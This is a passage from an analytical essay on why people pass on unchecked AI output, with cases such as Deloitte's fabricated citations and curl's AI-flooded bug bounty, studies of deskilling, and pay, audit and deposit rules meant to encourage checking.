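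King dropped Buscaglia, much like the syndicator in the invented example, but nobody outside the company knows whether that saved it any business. Within a day Buscaglia's name was in news reports across the country, and he doubted that his career would recover. He accepted full responsibility, but Bell wrote that people had made choices "at every step in the process" that allowed the failure to happen (quoted in Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*). Chicago Public Media now requires its own editors to review licensed content.

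### Content mills and invented authors

A content mill produces large amounts of cheap text, usually to fill web pages and attract visitors from search engines. The best-known scandal involving one came in 2023, when Sports Illustrated's website turned out to carry product reviews credited to invented authors. The magazine cut ties with the supplier, AdVon Commerce. Bauder counts the affair among AI shortcuts that backfired, but the evidence for invented authors is stronger than the evidence for AI text, because the magazine's publisher said at the time that AdVon had assured it people wrote and edited the reviews. The publisher, like the Sun-Times, had relied on its supplier.

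When work is published under an invented author's name, the low-paid writer has no byline reputation to protect and so loses one of the few personal reasons to be careful. A reader who spots an error also can't find out who made it.

Newspapers were already buying unchecked text before chatbots were in common use. In 2012 the Sun-Times and the Chicago Tribune stopped using articles from Journatic, an outside supplier accused of plagiarism and fake bylines. AI has since made unchecked text cheaper to produce.

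The cheapest version of the business no longer needs a writer for each article. A reporter at 404 Media paid a freelancer on Fiverr to build a news site that ChatGPT would fill automatically, at a total cost of $365.63. Within a week the site had published dozens of articles in perfect English, and as far as the reporter could tell, they were accurate. At 40 articles a week for a year, the initial cost would be about 18 cents an article. The four-minute check from the fifty-cent example costs 40 cents, more than twice as much. Paying writers more per article could not restore that check, because the freelancer's job ends once the site works.

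Removing the middlemen does not guarantee that anyone checks the work either. *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals about the future* (Nuñez, 2026) describes a freelancer who had published fake stories with major newsrooms. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, uncovered them after a suspicious pitch led him to investigate both the writer and the writing. The other newsrooms presumably had editors who read the stories, but reading a story for style and structure will not show that its sources are fake.

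### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A case at a large consulting firm suggests that low pay may not be the main reason people pass on AI errors. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist.

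A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist, who contacted the department on August 22. In emails and letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, a senior official asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of that day. The inquiry listed two nonexistent books attributed to a real author, Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed she had not written them. It also listed a real article by Terry Carney, which Deloitte had cited under the wrong title to support a point about software design. According to the inquiry, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

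Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of September 2, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. The client had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze computer code. But at the end of the project, the team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, two tasks that Deloitte described as related to publishing. For the citations, staff gave the AI their full list of sources, their draft citations and a style guide.

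Few people would expect a formatting job to produce references to books that don't exist. The staff had supplied the sources, so they may have thought that only the punctuation would change. In the contract models, a worker who thinks the AI is very unlikely to make a mistake has little reason to check its output, however well the job pays.

Deloitte said in its September letter that everyone on the team had been trained on the importance of reviewing AI output against source materials, and that a review had corrected some errors but missed others. On October 14 its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologized in a letter to the department, in which Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if someone looked over the citations without comparing each one with its source, so the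 case is evidence of inadequate checking rather than no checking at all.

### Who paid for Deloitte's errors

The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original contract value, and Deloitte refunded it. The department argued that this payment had been for a final report of professional quality and that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI.

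A refund of this size should have made checking worthwhile for the firm. Suppose the report had 150 references, each took five minutes to look up, and an hour of staff time cost A$200. Checking would have taken 12.5 hours and cost A$2,500. That is worth spending to avoid a loss of A$97,587 if the chance of being caught is more than about one in 40, even before counting the damage to the firm's reputation. The reference count, checking time and hourly rate are invented, but the conclusion would hold with much less favorable numbers.

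The person who prepared the footnotes had different incentives from the firm, though. That person did not owe the department a refund, and may have had a deadline, limited hours or other work to do. Deloitte could not tell from a neat list of citations whether anyone had looked them up. This is moral hazard inside a firm, and a good salary does not remove it unless the employee fears losing the job over a bad footnote.

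The case shows that low pay is not necessary for passing on AI errors, but pay may still matter to a freelancer who earns $15 for 500 words. The released letters do not reveal who prepared the citations, what they earned or how long they had.

Deloitte's chief executive apologized for the firm, and the departments blacked out the names of most Deloitte staff before releasing the letters. Deloitte had signed the contract and wanted more government work, so it could not simply blame a junior employee. In the "Heat Index" newspaper case, by contrast, the freelancer was the only person whose name became widely known for the errors.

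The public also received incomplete information about the errors. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had advised its client of their nature and cause. The client disputed this and said nobody had told it that AI was to blame. After correcting the report on September 26, Deloitte wrote that the changes did not affect the findings. The public notice accompanying the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) mentions a small number of corrections to references and footnotes, but not the errors in the summary of the court case, which Deloitte had listed separately.

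### Other consulting reports

Deloitte had a similar lapse in Canada to the one in its Australian report. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, November 2025) described a healthcare report for a provincial government that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. The report was meant to help with a shortage of nurses and doctors.

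KPMG, another large consulting firm, withdrew a report about AI agents that it had released in October 2025. Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, writes that GPTZero examined the report's 45 citations and found fabrications and mangled references. Moon (2026) also covered the case in *A report on the benefits of AI*. GPTZero sells AI detection, so it profits from publicity about such failures, but anyone can check whether a cited source exists without using the company's detector. The report had been public for about eight months when the story came out.

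In August 2026 TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported that a third firm, PwC, had published several reports with fabricated citations and fake footnotes between 2024 and 2026. The evidence that AI wrote these reports is more circumstantial than in the Australian case, where the firm confirmed it.

### What the well-paid and low-paid cases share

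The people involved varied widely in pay and prestige, but the items they left unchecked were similar. A book title or citation is quick to check, but checking dozens is tedious. A fake one looks as convincing as a real one, and a fake citation may look even better because it can exactly match the sentence it supports.

In both "Heat Index" and the Australian case, the buyer relied on the supplier's reputation. The Sun-Times trusted King, and the department expected the highest level of quality assurance from Deloitte. Neither buyer appears to have asked for proof that anyone had checked the sources. A book blogger and a welfare academic found the errors. They had no contract with anyone involved, but they knew the subject well enough to notice them.

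Written rules did not help much either. King and the Inquirer banned AI-generated content, and Deloitte trained its staff to compare AI output with the sources. Neither the bans nor the training gave the companies a way to see whether people had complied. A list showing who looked up each source and where they found it would have made omissions visible, though someone could fill it in without doing the work.

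Deloitte could easily have afforded to check every citation, and a quarter of an hour would have been enough to check the reading list. Checking all of "Heat Index" would have taken much longer. It ran to 64 pages in the Sun-Times, and if each page took half an hour to verify, the job would have needed 32 hours, or $240 of a freelancer's time at $7.50 an hour. Whether Buscaglia's fee could cover that is unknown, but at $15 for 500 words, a freelancer would have to sell 16 articles to earn that much. Low pay is a plausible reason for the errors throughout the rest of the guide, but a weak excuse for those in the reading list.

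### Why counting incidents is misleading

The number of published incidents is a poor measure of how often people skip checks, because it also depends on how often someone notices. Ten scandals could come from companies issuing 1,000 unchecked reports if outsiders exposed one in 100, or from companies issuing only 20 if outsiders exposed half.

Outsiders also notice some errors much more readily than others. It is easy to prove that a famous novelist never wrote a listed book, and the mistake is amusing to share. A wrong cooking time, or a real study whose result the chatbot reversed, attracts less attention and takes longer to confirm. Freelancers who check a chatbot's reading list and delete the invented titles rarely make the news. King sold a similar summer guide with Buscaglia's byline in 2023, but that doesn't show whether he used AI for it or checked its contents.

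The mix of reported cases is equally unreliable as evidence about pay. Journalists and detection companies have good reason to examine reports from the largest consulting firms, because readers recognize the names and governments pay a lot for the work. Few people look up the sources in a $15 article about hammocks. Well-paid consultants could therefore make up most of the reported cases even if low-paid freelancers skipped checks far more often.

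Testing whether pay made the difference would require comparing articles by writers who did similar work for different fees. A syndicator could do this with its own archive by drawing 200 old articles at random, half from its lowest-paid assignments and half from its best-paid ones on the same kinds of subject, and having someone look up every named book, expert and study. The comparison would be imperfect, since better writers may get the better-paid assignments, but it would include articles that nobody complained about, which the incident reports leave out.

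## Studies of whether reliance on AI erodes the ability to check

A worker who passes on AI output unread also misses a chance to practice checking. If checking is a skill that fades without practice, later checks will take longer and catch fewer errors, giving the worker even less reason to do them. A worker who stopped checking because it didn't pay might no longer be able to do it well if it later became worth their while financially.

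In the fifty-cent summary example, a check took four minutes and caught every error. The table shows what would happen if the worker became slower at checking and missed more errors. The last two columns assume that the worker's time is worth $6 an hour and that work is scarce, so skipping a check frees time for something else but not for more summaries.

| Check takes | Errors caught | Earnings per hour of checked work | Cost of each error caught | Break-even fine |
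|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 100% | $6.00 | $8 | $39.50 |
| 6 minutes | 60% | $4.27 | $20 | $99.50 |
| 8 minutes | 40% | $3.31 | $40 | $199.50 |

In the second row, a check costs 60 cents of the worker's time and finds an error in 3% of summaries, so each error caught costs $20. Since the buyer notices only a fifth of errors, the penalty for each one noticed has to be $100, including the 50 cents withheld.

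A $50 fine would therefore keep a practiced worker checking, but it would not get a worker whose skill had fallen to the level in the second row to resume checking. Lost skill also changes which checks are worth doing. If an error does $15 of damage, checking is worthwhile for the practiced worker but not for the rusty one. The rusty worker who skips the check is therefore no longer under-verifying, although readers get more errors than before.

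Workers can get less practice at spotting errors even if they check every summary. A worker who checks 12 summaries an hour will see an error about every 100 minutes if the AI gets 5% of them wrong, and less than once every eight hours if it gets 1% wrong.

The skill losses in the table are invented. Most research on real losses compares people who had AI with people who did not, so it measures the effect of using AI rather than the effect of skipping checks. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking raters were more accurate in the later round, when many of them had more experience, which hints that practice helps.

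### Three meanings of deskilling

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes an expert who stops practicing and gets worse from a novice who never gets good. An older meaning of "deskilling" comes from Harry Braverman, who argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers redesign jobs to require less skill. A worker in such a job may be as able as ever, but the employer no longer uses or pays for the ability.

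To show that experts lose a skill, researchers have to test the same people before and after a period of relying on AI. To show that novices fail to acquire one, they have to compare those who learn with AI and those who learn without it. Braverman's claim is about jobs, so tests of individual ability cannot settle it.

### Losing a skill: colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that experts get worse after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction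 and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of centers without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. For example, Poland's bowel cancer screening program was suspended on January 1, 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

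The results with AI switched on add to the doubt, because doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors' skill had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the second explanation is even partly right, the headline figures overstate how much skill the doctors lost.

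Even a real drop might reflect less effort rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, but had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The distinction between effort and skill matters to a buyer of piecework because a better pay rule can restore effort immediately but cannot restore lost skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Mori worked on both studies.

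| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%. Their detection rate also did not rise with AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors clearly benefited from the AI, but an average of about a year and a half passed between their first and last phases, and what they learned in that time could hide a loss of skill.

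Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the doctors' unassisted work was measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would not help a summary writer who, like the Polish doctors, is still using AI regularly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

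### Never acquiring a skill: programmers and crowd workers

The evidence on learning is better because researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

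The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, about 15% of the available marks (the paper gives 17%), and was not significantly faster on average. The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to verification. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison, but they offer a plausible reason for the gap. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, compared with one error for the typical programmer with AI.

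How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four programmers who had the AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Four who repeatedly asked the AI to check or repair their code scored lowest, averaging 24%. The groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the higher scorers may simply have been better programmers. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores, so buyers who disable paste may not get workers to think more about what they submit.

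Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, although The Next Web describes them as mostly junior engineers. The experiment therefore shows that AI can stop experienced programmers from learning a new tool. It is weaker evidence about people still learning to program.

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes an experiment by Sankaranarayanan that found a larger gap. People with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people whose AI use was more guided. When both groups later had to maintain software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the guided group. Both groups had used AI, so the difference comes from how they used it.

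*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports two experiments that recruited workers from Prolific, which brings them closer to piecework. Participants solved fraction problems, and some had a chatbot that had been given the answers, which the researchers then took away without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final three problems and the others solved 74%. That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had removed weak participants less thoroughly from the AI group. In a second experiment that corrected this, the AI group solved 71% and the others 77%.

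These people could already do fractions, and the session lasted about 15 minutes, so few of them can have lost the skill. More likely, they had missed the practice the others got, or had become less willing to try. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. The difference was smaller and not significant in the second experiment. A worker who gives up sooner will also check less well, whatever their ability.

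In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) charged people for AI hints on logic puzzles. A correct solution earned 15 cents, and a hint cost either 1.5 or 2.7 cents. People with the cheaper hints asked for about twice as many, though the evidence for that difference is weak. In the final round, which had no AI, they were as accurate as everyone else but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who never had access to AI. Time spent thinking before asking for a hint predicted improvement better than the number of hints did.

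If one short session of AI use slowed checking by the worker in the fifty-cent example as much as it slowed puzzle-solving in Wu and colleagues' study, and reduced the share of errors caught by the same proportion as performance fell in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the break-even fine would rise from $39.50 to about $52. That is a much smaller change than in the table of invented losses, and it is only a rough estimate because puzzles and fractions are a poor stand-in for fact-checking. Nobody knows whether the effect would grow over months of daily use or level off.

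### When AI teaches

Practicing with AI can also improve people's unaided work. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 people five principles of clear professional writing. Some then practiced by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, some practiced alone and the rest did not practice. Those who used AI put in less effort, making about a quarter as many keystrokes as those who practiced alone. Yet in a test without AI, their letters were better by 0.38 standard deviations, and they were still ahead a day later. In another experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten improved as much as people who practiced with the tool, which suggests that they learned more from a good example than they would have from their own unaided attempts.

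Research on beginning programmers is also more encouraging than Shen and Tamkin's result. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), novices who had learned with an AI code generator worked without it a week later and did about as well as those who had learned without one.

Cover letters differ from Trio in that the AI tool applied the same five principles that the graders used, so its output was a reliable model to copy. Brevity and clear formatting are visible on the page, but an invented figure looks the same as a real one. A freelancer could therefore learn to write like a good chatbot without getting better at noticing its errors.

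The negative experiments have the same limitation. Wu and colleagues' hints were always right, Liu and colleagues' chatbot had the answers, and Shen and Tamkin's assistant could write correct code for both tasks. None of the experiments tested whether people who had relied on AI became worse at catching its mistakes. They measured the ability to do the work unaided, which probably helps with checking but is a different skill.

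### Jobs redesigned around repair

Translation is the clearest example of the deskilling Braverman described. According to *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), clients often run a text through an AI tool before a translator sees it and regard the result as nearly finished, which reduces the translator's job to "fixing" it. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that the same is now happening to online freelancers, who have less protection because translators at least have professional associations that publish guidance on rates.

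The translators' case fits only half of Braverman's argument, because their job has lost status and pay without necessarily becoming easier. Clients pay less for post-editing, as if it required less skill, but *From Producing to Validating* points out that repairing a fluent, inaccurate draft can take more care than translating from scratch.

*From Producing to Validating* also predicts that people who spend years on repairs will neither keep their old craft nor build a new one. This may be too pessimistic about checking. A post-editor who works carefully practices finding errors every day, even if their own writing gets rusty, but one who skims to earn enough at the rate offered practices neither writing nor checking.

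Programmers' own accounts suggest that AI reduces some kinds of checking but not others. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers said that with AI they less often stepped through code line by line or reviewed colleagues' changes, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They said they found and fixed bugs about as much as before.

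*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. An AI assistant made agents faster and raised customers' ratings, most of all for the agents who had been rated lowest. It did not improve the study's objective measure of quality, which was based on customers coming back for more help. The experiment did not test how agents performed after losing the assistant, so it cannot show whether the weakest agents were learning or only relying on the AI.

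### Does it matter if the skill goes?

People have given up many skills to machines without much regret. Lira and colleagues cite studies in which drivers who rely on GPS have poorer spatial memory, but most drivers can live with that as long as the navigation works. By the same reasoning, a translator who can no longer write a first draft unaided has lost little if nobody will ever ask them to.

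A buyer who pays someone to catch an AI's errors does so because the AI still makes them, so the skill of checking is needed for as long as the job exists. The argument that AI makes a worker's skills obsolete is therefore a good one for drafting but not for checking. Some of the skill of checking comes from doing the work the AI has taken over. Someone who has translated hundreds of contracts knows which terms are easy to confuse and will look there first. If software could catch the remaining errors more cheaply than a person, the skill would be obsolete, but the buyer should then stop paying for human checks.

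Christian Catalini of the MIT Sloan School of Management and two co-authors worry that AI could leave too few people able to check work in the future. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that they think people learn to judge work by first doing it at a junior level, and that AI is taking over those junior tasks. Catalini calls this a "missing junior loop". They cite research that found employment among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs fell by about 16%. This suggests that fewer people are being trained, but it doesn't yet show that checkers have become less able.

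The argument is plausible because a firm that pays to train a junior may lose the resulting expert to another firm. A buyer of 50-cent summaries has even less reason to pay for training, since they may never deal with the same worker twice. But workers could also learn without junior work, by checking AI drafts with known errors and being told which ones they missed. Planted-error tasks could therefore give workers practice as well as an incentive to check, particularly when the AI's own mistakes have become rare.

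### How much of this applies to low-paid piecework

| Study | Participants | Claim it bears on | Work without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | Losing a skill | Fewer adenomas found |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors, 7 of them inexperienced | Losing or acquiring a skill | No significant change |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Not acquiring a skill | Lower quiz scores |
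| Liu and colleagues | Prolific workers | Missing practice, giving up sooner | Fewer problems solved |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 Prolific workers with degrees | Not acquiring a skill | Slower, equally accurate |
| Lira and colleagues | 2,238 people in the main experiment | Acquiring a skill | Better letters |

Most of the participants in these experiments were not low-paid pieceworkers. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat $150 for about an hour. Liu and colleagues also paid a flat fee, equivalent to roughly $12 to $14 an hour, regardless of whether the answers were right. Wu and colleagues came closest to a piece rate, paying $9 for just under an hour plus a bonus for each solved puzzle. A real piece rate gives people a stronger reason to let the AI do everything, and participants who did that in Shen and Tamkin's experiment tended to score poorly. The harm to learning could therefore be greater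 in piecework, but none of the experiments varied how people were paid.

The skill needed to check AI output also differs from job to job. The freelancer behind the "Heat Index" reading list needed no expertise to look up 15 book titles, so lack of practice cannot explain why he didn't. Checking a summary against a short article mostly takes time and patience. In jobs like these, the pay rule can explain why workers skip the check, even if they have lost no skill. The loop is a more serious threat in translation and programming, where someone who has lost the skill, or never had it, can read the whole draft carefully and still miss the mistake.

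## Pay, audit and liability rules tried in practice

Buyers and platforms have tried many rules to make careless work less profitable. They have seldom recorded whether workers then checked more, so most of the evidence is about what people submitted and how much of it was right. Some of the most detailed records come from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws in software. Bounty hunters are not typical pieceworkers, but they too can produce a report with a chatbot in minutes and leave someone else to check whether it is correct.

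### Paying for the check itself

A buyer can pay separately for producing an item and for checking it. In the fifty-cent summary example, where producing takes one minute and checking takes four, the buyer could split the 50 cents into 10 cents for the summary and 40 cents for a documented check. A worker who checked everything would still make $6.00 an hour, while one who checked nothing would make $5.94 instead of $29.70. Adding a checking fee on top of the existing 50 cents would also work, but the fee would have to be about $1.98 per check, because a worker could otherwise earn more by generating further summaries in the four minutes a check takes.

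The buyer must be able to tell whether the worker did the check. Suppose the worker has to quote the source passage behind each figure, and making up plausible quotations takes a minute. A worker who does that earns about $15 an hour. If the buyer examines the quotations for one summary in ten and always spots invented ones, a fine of $2.50 removes the gain. If the buyer instead rechecked one summary in ten for errors, and had no other way of noticing them, the fine would have to be $79.50. Examining the quotations exposes a skipped check even when the AI was right, so the $2.50 fine does not have to rise as the AI improves. The scheme fails if a chatbot can find genuine quotations by itself, because the buyer then can't tell from them what the worker did.

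GitHub, the code-hosting company, asks for a record of this kind from people who report security flaws. Its *Raising the bar* requires each report to include a working proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack succeeds. Researchers may use AI but must validate its output before submitting it. A chatbot can write many of these demonstrations too, but that does less harm than invented quotations because the reviewer can run the demonstration to see whether it works.

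Hourly pay requires no record of each check, as long as no quota or timer turns it back into a piece rate. But a distant buyer cannot tell whether a billed hour was spent reading. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, argue that hours have become a poorer guide to the work behind a report, because AI lets consultants produce identical reports with very different amounts of human time. In *The Verification Shift* (2026), from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, Fahn and Jie Gong argue that reviewers rewarded for speed will approve work without checking it, so firms should hold them accountable for errors that surface later. Neither paper includes a test of its advice.

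### Gold questions and the pass mark

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* notes that large labeling platforms use gold questions to screen workers, decide whose labels to trust, and set bonuses and penalties. Unread AI output usually passes ordinary gold questions, so a platform that wants to test whether workers check the output has to use questions that chatbots often get wrong.

Even then, the result depends on the pass mark. Suppose the AI gets half of the ten chosen questions wrong, and a careful worker catches nine in ten of its mistakes. Someone who submits the AI's answers unread has a 0.1% chance of getting all ten right, while the careful worker has a 60% chance. A platform that suspended people for a single mistake would therefore suspend four in ten careful workers. If it allowed two mistakes, 99% of careful workers would pass, along with about 5% of those who submit the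 AI's answers unread.

The test also depends on the platform's own answers being right and on workers not sharing them. If the platform keeps its answers secret, workers can't share them, but a worker who fails also can't show that the answer key was wrong. The platform could retire each question after a few weeks and then publish the answer.

### The end of the curl bug bounty

curl is a free, widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its bug bounty paid only for valid reports, which resembles the accuracy pay in the contract models. But submitting a report was free, so people who sent in a chatbot's inventions lost nothing, and the project's maintainers had to work out whether each one was true.

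*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described a security team of seven experienced maintainers who received three or four reports a week. Assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several of them. Producing a report can take far less time than assessing it. Suppose that a chatbot drafts a report in ten minutes, that one draft in a hundred is valid, and that a valid report earns $1,000. Someone who submits every draft unchecked then earns $60 an hour. If the team takes six hours to assess each report, it spends 600 hours for every valid one.

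Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, tried other remedies before ending the bounty. He made people declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. In January 2026 the project received seven submissions within sixteen hours and had received 20 since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. The project closed the bounty on February 1.

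The project moved its vulnerability reporting to GitHub, found that unsatisfactory, and in March returned to HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports, without offering any reward. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that 15% to 16% proved to be real vulnerabilities, a share at or above the 2024 level, before the flood of AI reports. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had almost disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

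The maintainers were nevertheless busier than ever. Stenberg estimated in May that they were receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 43% of reports earlier in the year identified an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability. At seven reports a week, these shares give roughly one vulnerability, three ordinary bugs and three reports of neither. So the team may have been handling nearly as many useless reports a week as the total it received each week in 2025.

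The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so that its maintainers could rest, but customers with paid support contracts still got full service (Stenberg 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). In October, about ten new reports arrived a day for several days, and the project limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, according to Stenberg's newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

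From October 26, people had to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw but saw no way to avoid it. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks people to explain problems briefly in their own voice rather than paste in long AI-generated explanations.

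### Did removing the money work?

Stenberg credits a change in tooling, not the end of the bounty. When someone asked on social media what the project had changed, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, which supports his explanation.

Programs that still paid, though, received more bad reports. *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, published by Computing, says that submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false or poor. On October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, blaming a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to Markovic (2026), *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug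 bounty*. People reporting to Google had access to the same improved tools as people reporting to curl. The comparison is rough because the two programs cover different software and attract different reporters, but it suggests that better tools brought curl the good reports and that the lack of a reward helped keep the bad ones away.

None of these figures shows whether reporters checked more. At curl, invented reports disappeared while AI use rose until every report involved it. This could have happened because models improved, even if people read the output no more carefully.

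Exaggerated reports also continued without a reward. In November a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found one completely wrong. The wrong report proposed a patch that would have introduced the flaw the report warned about.

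### Deposits, fees and holdbacks

When submitting is free, checking a report and discarding it if it is wrong spares the reporter only some embarrassment. A deposit adds a financial reason to check. If an AI-written report has a 5% chance of being valid and an invalid one forfeits $25, a reliable check saves $23.75 on average, so the reporter has a reason to spend up to about $24 worth of time on it. The contracting paradox still applies, because if AI improves until 90% of reports are valid, the same check saves only $2.50.

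A small deposit also does little to deter unchecked reports when the reward is large. With a $25 deposit and a $10,000 reward, sending an unchecked report is worthwhile if its chance of being valid is above about one in 400. Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, suggests a deposit of about $100 and expects even that to make a huge difference. A $100 deposit raises the threshold to about one in 100.

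Several bounty platforms for cryptocurrency software charge people to submit reports, but they treat honest mistakes differently. Code4rena's *Bounties* requires 25 USDC (about $25), which the platform keeps if the report is invalid. Under Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, people who are wrong in good faith get their money back, but those who send spam, AI-generated reports or deliberately exaggerated claims do not. Ethereum's submission form requires a payment that is not refunded even if the report is valid. Sherlock requires collateral for most programs, and its senior auditors review each report before the client decides.

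A non-refundable fee gives people the same reason to check as a deposit of equal size. It also charges those who are right, but it avoids arguments about who was honest. Ethereum's program destroys ("burns") the payment, so it gains nothing by rejecting a report. A platform that keeps deposits gains from rejecting reports, which makes a right of appeal important. Code4rena allows appeals and chooses the judges. Its refund rules cover valid and invalid reports but do not mention reports it closes because the client failed to respond within 14 days.

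Requiring a deposit with each report favors people with savings as well as people who are careful. For someone earning $6 an hour, a $25 deposit is more than four hours' pay and a $100 deposit is nearly 17 hours' pay. A careful person without savings cannot afford to submit even one report, while someone with savings can risk the deposits on ten doubtful ones.

A holdback is easier on poor workers because the buyer withholds part of what they have already earned and releases it later. The $2.50 fine for a fake record in the summary example could come from the pay for five summaries. But workers have to trust the buyer to release the money, and someone has to find any errors before then. The journalist who exposed Deloitte's false citations contacted the Australian government seven weeks after the date on the final report, so a 30-day holdback would have expired.

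A duty to redo faulty work, like Safelite's, also avoids an upfront payment, but it deters little when a chatbot can produce the replacement.

### Rankings, caps and smaller rewards

Some programs limit access instead of charging for it. GitHub warns that submitting findings it has already ruled out may lower a person's reputation on HackerOne. In July 2026 it split its bounty into public and private schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). It also created an invitation-only tier and cut rewards by at least half at every severity level, according to Krčmář in *GitHub snižuje odměny za hlášení chyb*. A critical flaw now earns $10,000 instead of $20,000 to $30,000.

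A smaller reward discourages people from submitting reports that are unlikely to earn it, but it gives those who still submit no new reason to check their work. It also makes careful research less profitable. The reputation rule rewards checking because a reporter with a good record has something to lose. Newcomers have much less to lose, and an invitation-only tier can shut out a good researcher who has not had the chance to build a record.

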